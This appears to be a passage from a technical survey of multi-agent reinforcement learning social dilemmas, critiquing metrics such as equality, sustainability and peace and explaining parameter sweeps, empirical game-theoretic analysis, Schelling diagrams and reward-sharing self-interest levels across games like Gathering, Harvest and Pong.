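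In Cleanup, agents can earn equal rewards even when some do more of the cleaning than others. Wei and colleagues therefore applied the equality formula to the time each agent spent cleaning as well as to its reward. Pairs of agents with the envy and guilt terms of Hughes and colleagues scored 0.60 for equality of reward but only 0.22 for equality of work. Wei and colleagues attribute the reduction in inequality mainly to the free-rider letting the cleaner have some of the apples, not to the pair cleaning more. Pairs using their own method, which combines altruism with a preference for equal rewards, scored 0.77 for reward and 0.74 for work, and earned more than twice as much as the pairs with envy and guilt terms.

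### Sustainability

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t^i\right], \qquad t^i = \mathbb{E}\left[t \mid r^i_t > 0\right]$$

Here $r^i_t$ is the reward of agent *i* at step *t*, and $t^i$ is the average step at which that agent receives a positive reward. If the agents in the even group collect apples steadily over all 1,000 steps, their sustainability is about 500. If they collect them all steadily in the first 100 steps, it is about 50. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* includes a simple program for Cleanup that always walks to the nearest apple and never cleans. Its sustainability score is 16, as expected when nobody cleans the river.

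The metric does not measure how much the agents collect. In the same paper's results for Gathering, a simple learning algorithm has a sustainability of 508 and the best policy has 503, although the best policy is six times as productive. Agents in Gathering cannot exhaust the supply of apples, so a good score there is not evidence of restraint.

Demir and colleagues describe sustainability as a measure of how evenly rewards are spread over time, but the average time at which rewards are collected cannot show this. A group that collects half its apples in the first ten steps and half in the last ten scores about 500, the same as a group that collects at a steady rate. A group that waits until the end and then collects all the apples scores close to 1,000.

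The formula also gives every agent equal weight, however little it collects. Suppose the leader of the lopsided group collects its 37 apples steadily, while each of the others finds its only apple at about step 20. Sustainability is then (500 + 20 + 20 + 20)/4 = 140, which looks like an early collapse. Yet the average apple was eaten at step 464, and the supply lasted all episode. The score is low because three agents collected nothing after about step 20. An agent that never collects an apple has no average time, so researchers must decide whether to leave it out or give it a value. Recording the number of apples on the map throughout the episode would show whether the resource had run out.

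### Peace

$$P = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_T}{T}\right]$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of agents in play at step *t*, excluding those timed out after a hit. Peace is the average of $n_t$ over the episode and ranges from 0 to *N*. If nobody in the even group fires, its peace is 4. If the leader of the lopsided group hits each of the others 20 times, and each hit removes an agent for 25 steps, the three victims lose a total of 3 × 20 × 25 = 1,500 steps, and peace is (4 × 1,000 − 1,500)/1,000 = 2.5.

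A score of 4 is perfect for four agents, but in a group of twelve it would mean eight were missing on average. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) avoids this problem by defining peace as the proportion of time steps in which agents are not tagged, so the lopsided group would score 0.625. Both versions depend on the length of the time-out. If each hit removed an agent for only 10 steps, the same 60 hits would give a peace of 3.4 instead of 2.5.

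The peace metric misses failed attacks because it only measures the time agents spend out of the game. Agents get a perfect peace score if they fire constantly but always miss, or if, in Gathering, they never land the second hit needed to remove a rival. Measuring how often agents fire their beams would reveal both kinds of aggression.

A high peace score can also result from deterrence rather than goodwill. If the three poorer agents learn to stay away from the leader's territory, the leader no longer needs to tag them, and peace rises from 2.5 to 4. They may still get only one apple each. Less peace can also accompany better outcomes for the group. Perolat and colleagues saw efficiency and sustainability rise late in training as peace fell.

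### Equality as a goal

Equality is the most disputed of the four metrics, because many researchers also want agents to achieve it. That aim is reasonable if the agents are alike, but less so if they have different abilities or roles. In one of Demir and colleagues' games, five agents receive 1.5 points per apple and five receive 0.5. If each agent eats ten apples, their returns are 15 and 5, and equality is 0.75 even though all ten agents behaved the same way. For equality to reach 1, the low-reward agents would have to eat three times as many apples as the others.

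Demir and colleagues studied what happens when training pushes such agents towards equal rewards. They created unequal versions of Coins and Harvest and tested two methods. One was inequity aversion, which adds penalties for envy and guilt. The other was social value orientation with a target of 45°, which an agent meets when its reward equals the average reward of the others.

Both methods went wrong in the version of Harvest with unequal rewards. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents received such heavy penalties for falling behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. Under social value orientation, the two types tagged others equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues concluded that the low-reward agents were targeting them, since tagging a richer agent narrows the reward gap. They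 could see this only because they calculated peace separately for each type.

Their solution is to compare each agent with what it could have earned itself. They illustrate the idea with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and always serves five extra years. If this prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector serves five years and the cooperator three. Judged by the raw sentences, the defector seems to be the victim. Demir and colleagues therefore rescale each agent's rewards:

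$$\hat e_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}}$$

In the training method, $e_i$ is a running total of the agent's rewards that gives less weight to older ones, and the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values that total has reached so far. Rescaling the prisoners' sentences in the same way gives both players the same set of payoffs: 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 0.67 for mutual cooperation, 0.33 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector.

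Demir and colleagues also gave some types of agent stronger social motives than others, and let agents estimate how others were doing from what they could see and what their neighbours told them. With all three changes, inequity-averse agents in the unequal-reward version of Coins learned to collect only their own coins. In Harvest, the low-reward agents no longer singled out the high-reward ones. In another version of Harvest, where half the agents had a wider beam, ordinary inequity aversion had widened the gap in returns between the two types, and the modified form removed it.

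These results are good evidence that pushing unequal agents towards equal rewards can backfire. They are weaker evidence for the rescaling itself, because Demir and colleagues mainly compare the original methods with versions that include all three changes. They also set the strength of the social motives by hand. For inequity aversion in Coins, they multiplied the social terms by 4 for the low-reward agent and by 12 for the high-reward agent, so some of the improvement could come from stronger motives rather than from comparing the agents' rewards more fairly.

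A defender of the simple metric can reply that the paper objects to equality as an incentive, and that its evaluation does not use the Gini coefficient. As a description, 0.75 is correct, since half the group received three times as much as the other half. Whether this is unfair is a separate question. The formula also works for any quantity that cannot be negative, so it can be applied to apples eaten instead of points, which gives the ten agents a score of 1.

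Rescaling has its own weakness because an agent's range depends on what other agents have allowed it to get. An agent that has been kept away from the apples has a low maximum, so a single apple can put it at the top of its range. It then briefly seems to be doing as well as it can, even though its raw returns would show that it is poor.

### Fairness between groups

A different objection is that some inequalities matter more than others. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on gaps between agents with and without a "sensitive attribute", such as an impairment that slows them down. Its main standard is demographic parity, which requires both groups to have the same average expected return. A stricter version, conditional statistical parity, requires this within each subgroup of otherwise comparable agents.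 A third standard, counterfactual fairness, requires that an agent's expected return stay the same if every agent's attribute were switched.

Demographic parity and the Gini coefficient can rank the same two outcomes in opposite orders. Suppose two fast agents earn 19 and 1, and two slow agents also earn 19 and 1. Both groups average 10, so parity is perfect, but equality (1 minus the Gini coefficient) is only 0.55. If instead the fast agents earn 12 each and the slow ones 8 each, equality rises to 0.9, but the group averages differ by 4.

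La Malfa and colleagues built parity into Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common learning algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in each update. Their version, Fair-PPO, adds a penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = w_1\left|\bar G_1 - \bar G_0\right| + w_2\left|\bar V_1 - \bar V_0\right|$$

Here $\bar G_1$ and $\bar G_0$ are the average returns of the groups with and without the attribute in the last episode, and $\bar V_1$ and $\bar V_0$ are the average returns that the algorithm predicts for them from the current state. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how much past and expected gaps count. The researchers tried 25 combinations of weights, including zero for both, which gives ordinary PPO.

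One test used Allelopathic Harvest, a game in which some agents prefer red berries and others blue, and each side tries to spread its own colour. Half the agents on each side can move only every second turn. Several versions of Fair-PPO had a smaller gap between fast and slow agents than ordinary PPO. They earned lower rewards, but their individual returns were no more unequal by the Gini index. Trained agents too can do well on one of these kinds of fairness and badly on the other. A rival method called FEN had the smallest gap between the groups, but much greater inequality between individuals and much lower average rewards than the other methods.

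The other test was a hospital simulation in which three learning agents send patients to wards, assign escorts and move doctors around. Fairness here means treating patients with and without impaired mobility equally. Ordinary PPO treated about 106 patients a day, with a gap of 6.83 between the two groups' rewards. The fairest Fair-PPO policy in the main comparison reduced the gap by 22%, to 5.31, but treated only 69 patients a day. A milder version treated as many patients as PPO and reduced the gap by 3%.

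One argument for the Gini coefficient over the parity gap is that the gap is an absolute difference, so it shrinks when everyone's returns fall by the same proportion. If returns of 12, 12, 8 and 8 all halve, the gap falls from 4 to 2 while equality stays at 0.9. In an earlier version of the Fair-PPO paper, under the same title, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported that the gap in Allelopathic Harvest fell by up to 50–60%. However, in the four fairest settings for demographic parity, both fast and slow agents lost between 44% and 56% of their rewards. In one of these settings both groups lost 47%, which narrows the gap between their averages by 47% but leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

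The Gini coefficient can also be computed without deciding which attributes count as sensitive. In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, raising α gives worse-off agents more weight during training, and this mostly lowered the Gini coefficient in both Harvest and Cleanup. But because the coefficient ignores group membership, it cannot show whether the slow agents are always the poor ones. Comparing group averages can reveal this.

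Neither measure shows whether a disadvantaged group is better off in absolute terms. In the hospital simulation, a method called SOTO treated 240 patients a day, more than three times as many as the fairest Fair-PPO policy, but its gap was 9.10, compared with 5.31 for that policy. Impaired patients might still have done better under SOTO, but checking this would require comparing their average reward under the two methods.

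## Changing the environment to see how behaviour responds

A beam-use rate of 0.1 or an equality score of 0.6 means little on its own, so researchers compare it with the score of agents trained under slightly different conditions. In a parameter sweep, they train new agents at each of many settings of an environment parameter and compare the behaviour the agents learn.

A sweep of scarcity in Gathering could run like this:

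1. Choose a parameter with a social meaning. Here it is the time an apple takes to reappear, which controls how scarce apples are.
2. Choose the settings, such as 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps.
3. At each setting, train a new pair of agents from scratch for the same number of steps, keeping the map, the time-out and the learning algorithm the same.
4. Repeat the training with several random seeds. A seed fixes the chance events in a run, such as the network's starting values and the exploratory actions.
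5. Switch off learning, let each trained pair play more episodes and calculate the indicator, such as the beam-use rate.
6. Plot the indicator against the parameter, showing each training run as well as the average.

Five settings with ten seeds each take 50 training runs, and a second parameter with five settings raises this to 250.

The agents must be new at each setting because trained agents keep behaviour they learned elsewhere. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) calls this approach comparative statics, a term from economics. It compares the settled behaviour of separate populations without modelling how one population would move from one state to another. A sweep can therefore show that agents become aggressive when they learn where apples are scarce, but not that a peaceful group would start fighting if its apples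 ran short.

### Scarcity in Gathering and teamwork in Wolfpack

In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues varied both how quickly apples reappeared and how long time-outs lasted. After 40 million training steps, agents trained with scarce apples and long time-outs used their beams often, while those trained with plentiful apples or short time-outs used them less.

A simple calculation shows why both parameters could matter. Suppose an agent can gather at most 20 apples in 100 steps. If 40 appear, two agents can both gather at full speed, so removing a rival gains nothing. If only 20 appear, each agent gets 10, and one that removes its rival for all 100 steps gets 20. With a time-out of 10 steps, the attacker gains only one extra apple, which may be less than it loses by spending time aiming. Leibo and colleagues saw peaceful behaviour at the highest abundance, and they also explain it by the lack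 of benefit from removing a rival when apples reappear faster than a single agent can collect them.

The differences between settings emerged early in training and mostly lasted. When beam use did change later, it almost always increased.

In Wolfpack, the two parameters were the capture radius and the group bonus, which is the reward for a joint capture divided by the reward for a lone one. Increasing either led to more wolves per capture. The effect of the bonus is clearer evidence of cooperation because the bonus, unlike the radius, does not change which wolves count as present.

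### Changing the agents

The same method works for the agents' own parameters. Leibo and colleagues varied three of them in both games, with these results:

| Change to the agents | Beam use in Gathering | Lone captures in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor (later rewards count for more) | More | More |
| More stored experience | Less | Less |
| Larger neural network | More | Less |

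In Gathering, the discount factor matters because the benefit of an attack comes late. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 50 steps away is worth about 0.6 of an immediate one, but with a factor of 0.9 it is worth only about 0.005. Agents with a higher discount factor also defected more in Wolfpack, but Leibo and colleagues offer no similar explanation for that result.

A deep Q-network learns from stored experience, a collection of past steps. The researchers compared collections of 100,000 and one million steps. The larger one contains more examples of the other agent's behaviour. They suggest that in Gathering this helps agents avoid the beam more than it helps them aim it. In Wolfpack, it gives the wolves more opportunity to learn to coordinate.

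Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, because larger networks can learn more complicated policies. The harder behaviour to learn is aggression in Gathering, where attackers have to aim, and cooperation in Wolfpack, where wolves that hunt together have to coordinate.

This explanation fits both results, but Leibo and colleagues proposed it after seeing them. Researchers could test it by making aiming easier, for instance by widening the beam. If small networks are peaceful only because they cannot learn to aim, they should then become nearly as aggressive as large ones. Researchers could not predict the effect of network size in either game from a table of payoffs, because the table lists what each policy earns but not how hard it is to learn.

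### Walls, entrances and missing actions

A sweep can also change the layout of the map. To study inequality, Perolat and colleagues compared three maps that had the same number of apples in the same places and differed only in their walls. Each region had one entrance in the first map and three in the second, while the third map had no interior walls. All the agents could use the tagging beam, and their returns were most unequal on the single-entrance map.

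The early leader on the single-entrance map stayed ahead for a long time, but early success gave no such advantage on the maps with more entrances or no walls. This supports the idea that the leader had learned to keep others out, because a merely faster learner should have had a head start on every map.

Extra entrances make a region harder to defend, but they also shorten the walk into it. Running the same maps with the beam disabled would separate these effects. If inequality remained high on the single-entrance map, the walls themselves would be the cause, rather than agents using them to exclude others.

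Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam on an open map to see how tagging affected the supply of apples. Without time-outs to interrupt the harvest, agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, and sustainability was considerably lower.

### From competition to cooperation in Pong

When a sweep changes the reward scheme, returns from different settings can't be compared. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained two deep Q-networks to play Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Missing the ball always cost a player 1 point. They varied the reward for scoring from +1, as in ordinary competitive Pong, to −1, where both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out. The two players' rewards for each lost ball therefore sum to 0 at one end of the sweep and −2 at the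 other, even if play is identical in both settings.

The researchers instead counted events in the game:

| Reward for scoring | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| +0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| +0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

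The indicators changed at different reward values. Serving took longer as the reward for scoring fell, reaching about 400 frames when the reward was zero. This is roughly how long a restart takes if neither player chooses to serve and a random action eventually launches the ball. At zero or below, a new rally can only bring losses, so players have a reason to avoid serving. As the reward fell, rallies first became shorter, then jumped from about 6 hits to about 410 between −0.5 and −0.75. At the cooperative end of the range, the paddles sometimes settled at the edge of the screen and hit the ball straight across to each other almost indefinitely.

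Cooperation is already best for both players at scoring rewards higher than the one where the jump occurs. At −0.25, for example, both players lose points whenever the ball goes out, so an endless rally is the best outcome, but the agents trained there averaged only about five hits. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that a learning algorithm with more accurate estimates of future reward might produce clear cooperation at higher scoring rewards. The position of the jump is also uncertain because the ten games at each setting came from one trained pair. They show how much that pair's play varies, but not whether another pair trained in the same way would learn the same strategy.

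### Prices as an indicator

Johanson and colleagues used sweeps to test predictions from economics. In their game, Fruit Market, Apple Farmers are better at harvesting apples but earn 8 points for eating a banana and only 1 for eating an apple. Banana Farmers have the opposite skills and rewards. Agents can offer trades such as three apples for two bananas, and the game swaps the fruit when two nearby agents make compatible offers. The indicator is the price of an apple, which is the average number of bananas exchanged for it.

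The rules let agents trade at any price from three apples for one banana to one apple for three bananas, and any price in that range leaves both sides better off than eating the fruit they are good at harvesting. When apple and banana trees were equally common, agents settled on trading one apple for one banana. When apple trees were twice as common as banana trees, they settled on three apples for two bananas, or 0.67 bananas per apple.

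The full sweep multiplied the frequency of each kind of tree by factors from 0.2 to 5. Apple prices fell with more apple trees, as expected when supply grows, and rose with more banana trees, because buyers had more bananas to pay with. At the highest banana tree frequencies, agents also harvested slightly more apples.

Raising demand by increasing the reward for eating apples gave different results. The researchers expected buyers to offer more for apples and farmers to harvest more. When every agent received the higher reward, the price rose but production hardly changed, partly because many Apple Farmers ate their own apples at five times the normal reward. When only Banana Farmers received it, neither price nor production was affected.

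The number of banana trees and the reward for apples both seem to represent demand, but agents responded to them differently, so a researcher who varied only one could have drawn too broad a conclusion. Johanson and colleagues also influenced the price more directly by placing a marketplace on the map that always traded at a fixed ratio. Agents harvested more apples when that ratio made apples expensive. This suggests that farmers could respond to a high price, and that the problem in the reward sweep was that buyers did not learn to offer one.

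### Varying the maps and the population

All these results could depend on the maps and partners the agents met during training. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) varied the diversity of both. In one set of experiments, they trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 maps and tested them on 100 new ones. In four games, the gap between performance on training maps and new maps shrank as the number of training maps grew, and was close to zero at about 1,000. Behaviour measured after training on a single map may therefore be specific to that map.

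In the second set, the researchers varied the number of agents in the population from which each game drew its players. They measured the population's diversity by expected action variation, roughly the probability that two randomly chosen agents would act differently in the same situation. It is 0 if all agents always act alike and 1 if no two ever do. Larger populations were more diverse in all four games.

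One of these games was HarvestPatch, a six-player game about a shared supply of apples. Increasing the population from one to eight made behaviour much more diverse but had no detectable effect on reward, so a sweep that recorded only reward would have missed the change. However, the measure does not show whether the difference matters socially, because it counts two agents that take different routes to the same apple as different, just as it does a greedy agent and a restrained one.

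Each training run used one map, and some maps have many more apples than others. McKee and colleagues therefore used the same maps for every population size, so the first run with eight agents had the same map as the first run with one. Otherwise, the larger populations might have happened to get maps with more apples, and any resulting change in behaviour could have been mistaken for an effect of population size.

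### When agents learn to farm

*Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026), a more recent sweep, studied the conditions under which agents start to farm. The world contains a nutritious plant, a weed that crowds it out and a wild plant that grows at random and gives a small reward. Agents can gather the wild plant, or carry water to the nutritious one and remove the weeds around it. An episode lasts 1,024 steps and covers 40 cycles of summer and winter, and each training run has a million episodes.

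The researchers tested sixteen combinations of four growth rates for the wild plant and four discount factors. Their measures included the number of nutritious plants and how much agents foraged for wild plants, watered and removed weeds. Agents farmed only when wild food was scarce and the discount factor was high. When wild food was plentiful, they kept foraging even with a discount factor of 0.999. When wild food was scarce and the discount factor was low, they walked long distances to gather what little grew.

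A season lasts about 26 steps, so an agent with a discount factor of 0.999 values a reward one season away at about 97% of an immediate one. A factor of 0.9 would reduce this to less than 7%, too little to justify much work on next year's crop. In Gathering, greater weight on future rewards led to more attacks, while here it led to cultivation. A high discount factor therefore favours behaviour that brings rewards later, whether that behaviour is cooperative or hostile.

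This study shows the value of varying two parameters together. With a high discount factor, whether farming appeared depended on scarcity. If Hamon and colleagues had kept the discount factor low and varied only the wild plant's growth rate, they would have found no farming at any setting and might have concluded that scarcity was irrelevant.

The indicators also show how the transition happened. In one successful run, agents first lived by foraging. They then watered more and moved around less, and by about 500,000 episodes they relied on their crops. The run would have looked like a failure if it had been stopped during the foraging phase.

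### Finding the cause

A sweep is a controlled experiment, so with enough seeds it can establish that changing a parameter changes behaviour. It is less useful for explaining why, because changing one parameter often changes several things at once.

In Gathering, for example, a longer wait for apples makes rivals compete for fewer of them, but it also leaves agents with less to do. In the earlier calculation, reducing the supply from 20 apples per 100 steps to 10 halves the benefit of removing a rival for that time, from ten apples to five. It also halves the number of apples an agent misses while aiming. Some of the extra shots could therefore come from idle agents that miss few apples by firing. Researchers could check this with a version in which the beam has no effect. If agents still fired more when apples were scarce, competition would not fully explain the increase.

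Lengthening the time-out has similar side effects. It raises both the attacker's gain and the victim's loss. It also reduces the number of steps the two agents spend together, so they get less practice at aiming and dodging in 40 million steps of training.

Researchers sometimes combine parameters deliberately to save computing time. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. They set the payoffs with a single harshness value *D*:

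$$R = 1,\qquad P = 0,\qquad T = 1 + D,\qquad S = -D$$

Raising $D$ increases greed, $T - R$, and fear, $P - S$, by the same amount. Cooperation fell as $D$ rose, but this sweep cannot show whether the agents were responding to greed, fear or both. Separating the two effects would require varying $T$ and $S$ independently.

The learning algorithm can also produce effects that look like responses to incentives. Weng and Lee varied how much the agents explored, or acted randomly, during training. With payoffs unchanged, cooperation fell as exploration increased. They tested every group with the same low level of randomness, so the difference came from what the agents had learned, not from randomness during the test. Cooperation stayed high under harsh payoffs when exploration was low, but broke down under much milder ones when it was high. Two laboratories with different exploration settings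 could therefore disagree about how harsh a dilemma must be before cooperation fails.

All 900 agents shared one neural network, which received as input only the latest actions of an agent and its neighbours. When Weng and Lee also gave the network the current level of exploration and the progress of training, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased. This is good evidence that the decline came from the learning method. Researchers who vary scarcity or reward could check for a similar problem by repeating the sweep with another algorithm or a different amount of exploration. An effect that persists across these changes is more likely to come from the environment.

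### Seeds, grids and training time

Even a well-chosen parameter can give a misleading curve if there are too few training runs. Suppose three out of ten runs at some setting produce aggressive agents. A researcher who does only three runs has about a one-in-three chance of seeing only peaceful agents (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Johanson and colleagues had one population for each point on their supply and demand graphs, so the overall trend is more reliable than the position of any single point, whereas Weng and Lee trained 30 groups per setting.

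Averages can also hide two distinct outcomes. A mean beam-use rate of 0.1 could come from ten pairs that all fire at that rate, or from five pairs that never fire and five that fire at a rate of 0.2. In *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026), agents depend on a resource that recovers when they cooperate. They can end up cooperating while the resource is plentiful or defecting after it has run out, depending on their learning bias and the amount of the resource at the start. Averaging these outcomes would describe a state that neither kind of group reached.

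The spacing of the settings also matters. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, trained agents to move around a ring of 64 patches. Some agents, the cooperators, produce a resource that everyone consumes, and the others only consume it. These roles are fixed, so the agents learn only where to go. The researchers tried fifteen learning rates for each type, making 225 combinations, and ran each combination with at least ten seeds. In some combinations, the agents formed bands that travelled around the ring together.

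With the defectors' learning rate at 0.05, no bands travelled when the cooperators' rate was also 0.05, and bands travelled in every run when it was 0.2. A finer sweep showed that the number of runs with travelling bands rose from 0 to 19 out of 20 between cooperator rates of 0.079 and 0.126, whereas the first two points alone would also fit a gradual increase. A coarse grid can miss such a narrow transition, and it can miss a pattern entirely if the pattern occurs only between two neighbouring settings.

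The opposite mistake is to draw a sharp boundary where behaviour changes smoothly. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides its results into regimes using thresholds at the 60th percentile of its coordination and learning stability scores. About 40% of the results will exceed each threshold, however small the differences between them. The map is a useful summary, but the boundary is not in itself evidence of an abrupt change.

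The outcome of a sweep can depend on when training stops. Zhang and Zhao compared groups in which only the cooperators learned with groups in which both types learned at the same rate. After 200 episodes, total welfare was higher when both types learned (1,977) than when only the cooperators did (1,759). Between episodes 1,400 and 1,600, it was lower when both types learned, averaging 1,587 compared with 1,731. The longer comparison used only three seeds per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain. However, welfare was lower than for agents moving at random at every checkpoint from episode 20 onwards, so the finding that learning reduced welfare is more dependable than the ranking of the two conditions.

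## Working out which game the trained agents are playing

A parameter sweep can show that agents fire more when apples are scarce, but not whether an agent that stopped firing would earn less. To find out, researchers play trained policies against each other and compare the returns. This method, called empirical game-theoretic analysis, treats the choice of a whole policy as a single move in a much simpler game and estimates that game's payoffs by simulation.

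### Two players

In a two-player game, the analysis has four steps:

1. Sort the trained policies into a cooperative set and a defecting set.
2. Draw a policy for each player and let the two play an episode.
3. Repeat this for every pairing of the two sets until the average returns settle.
4. Enter the averages in a table, the empirical payoff matrix.

Suppose two peaceful agents playing together collect 30 apples each, and two aggressive agents collect 12 each. When an aggressive agent plays with a peaceful one, the aggressive agent collects 40 and the peaceful one 8.

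| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 30, 30 | 8, 40 |
| **Defect** | 40, 8 | 12, 12 |

R = 30, P = 12, S = 8 and T = 40. Greed, T − R, is 10 and fear, P − S, is 4. Since both are positive and the other dilemma inequalities hold, the agents are playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. If T were 26, greed would be −4 and the game would be a Stag Hunt. If T stayed at 40 but S were 15, fear would be −3 and the game would be Chicken.

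Leibo and colleagues took one set of policies from each end of their sweep and played them against each other at every combination of apple scarcity and time-out length in Gathering. Some combinations produced no dilemma, and most of the others produced a Prisoner's Dilemma. The greed in these dilemmas was the temptation to remove a rival. The fear arose because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressive agents typically take turns tagging each other, so each gets some.

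In Wolfpack, the cooperative policies came from settings with a large capture radius and group bonus, and the defecting ones from settings where both were small. The researchers found all three classic dilemmas in the game. Changing a single number in a game's rules can turn one dilemma into another, so the rest of the rules don't determine which dilemma it contains.

### More than two players

With twelve agents and two kinds of policy, a full table would need 2¹² = 4,096 cells. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number of cooperators matters, which leaves 13 possible groups. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, uses this shortcut to plot two curves, the average return from cooperating and the average return from defecting, against the number of other agents who cooperate.

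Let *C(x)* and *D(x)* be the returns from cooperating and defecting when *x* of the other agents cooperate. Hughes and colleagues call a game with *N* players a sequential social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

1. *C(N − 1) > D(0)*: mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection.
2. *C(N − 1) > C(0)*: mutual cooperation pays more than cooperating alone.
3. *D(x) > C(x)* when *x* is small (fear), when *x* is large (greed), or both.

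With two players, *C(1)*, *C(0)*, *D(1)* and *D(0)* are simply R, S, T and P.

The diagram also makes it easy to find the equilibria. Here are invented returns for a group of five:

| Others who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return from cooperating | 2 | 10 | 16 | 20 | 21 |
| Return from defecting | 0 | 6 | 18 | 26 | 30 |

An agent gets a higher payoff by cooperating when at most one other agent cooperates, and by defecting otherwise. In equilibrium, two agents cooperate and three defect. Each cooperator has one cooperating partner, and its payoff would drop from 10 to 6 if it defected. Each defector has two cooperating partners, and its payoff would drop from 18 to 16 if it cooperated.

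The group earns the most in total with four cooperators, but that outcome is not an equilibrium. Two cooperators and three defectors earn 2 × 10 + 3 × 18 = 74. The total rises to 100 with three cooperators and 110 with four, then falls to 105 with five.

In games like the Stag Hunt, the curves cross the opposite way, so defecting gives a higher payoff when few others cooperate and cooperating gives a higher payoff when many do. These games have two equilibria, at opposite ends of the diagram. If defecting gives a higher payoff at every point, the only equilibrium is universal defection.

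The five-player game meets all three conditions even though its best outcome includes a defector. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) exclude such games from their own definition in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, and note that the definition of Hughes and colleagues allows them.

### Taggers and non-taggers

Perolat and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams for their harvesting game, comparing policies that use the tagging beam with policies that don't. After 3,000 training episodes, taggers got higher returns than non-taggers no matter how many agents refrained from tagging. Tagging was therefore a dominant choice (best whatever the others did), and in the only equilibrium every agent tagged. However, the group's average return was highest with seven non-taggers.

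After 500 episodes, the diagram instead showed that when one agent switched from tagging to not tagging, the returns of all the others fell, whether they were taggers or not. Economists call this a negative externality. By 3,000 episodes, once there were more than five non-taggers, another agent giving up tagging harmed the other non-taggers but helped the remaining taggers.

Both diagrams used the same rules and map, but the policies had changed. The payoffs in a Schelling diagram depend on the policies' skills, which keep developing during training. A diagram drawn at episode 500 is therefore poor evidence about the choices agents face at episode 3,000.

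The early diagram also makes "cooperator" a doubtful name for an agent that doesn't tag. Its restraint made the others worse off, probably because the apples lost the protection that time-outs give them. Perolat and colleagues avoided this problem by using Schelling's neutral labels, left and right. They also drew diagrams comparing fast and slow agents, large and small networks, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, pairs in which neither side is the cooperative one.

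### How much reward agents must share

A payoff matrix can show that agents have a reason to defect without showing how hard that reason is to overcome. Willis and colleagues measure this by asking how much reward agents would need to share before cooperating became the best choice for each of them. They use reward exchange, the sharing scheme met earlier in Coop Mining, with *s* standing for the proportion of its own return that each agent keeps:

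$$R'_i = s\,R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

Here *n* is the number of agents and $R'_i$ is agent *i*'s return after the exchange. If *s* = 1, each agent keeps its whole return. If *s* = 1/*n*, every agent receives the group's average return, so each gains from anything that raises the total. The self-interest level, *s*\*, is the largest proportion that agents can keep while cooperating is still each agent's best choice, whatever the others do.

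In the invented Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a cooperating partner earns 30 at any value of *s*, while defecting earns 40*s* + 8(1 − *s*) = 8 + 32*s*. Cooperating therefore earns more if *s* is below 22/32, or about 0.69. Against a defecting partner, cooperating earns 40 − 32*s* and defecting earns 12, so *s* must be below 28/32, or about 0.88. Both conditions must hold, so *s*\* is the lower limit, about 0.69, and each agent must give away at least 31% of its return.

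For the standard games with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, Willis and colleagues found a self-interest level of 3/4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2/3 in both Chicken and the Stag Hunt. Greed and fear both motivate defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet it takes less sharing to resolve than the other two games, which each involve only one of these motives. The number of motives therefore does not reliably indicate how difficult a dilemma is.

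Nobody can do this calculation for a game on a map, because there are too many possible policies to check. The same researchers therefore estimated the level by experiment in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, using three games from the Melting Pot suite. Their procedure looks for the point at which selfish agents change their ways:

1. Train one agent alone, then gradually add others until the group is complete, with each agent learning from its own reward.
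2. Continue training the same policies while lowering *s* in steps.
3. Find the value of *s* with the highest average group return.
4. Choose the largest *s* whose group return is not significantly worse than that.

This is a demanding test because the agents start with selfish policies. If they still end up cooperating, the selfish pattern is probably no longer stable. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds and ran each step for 9,000 episodes.

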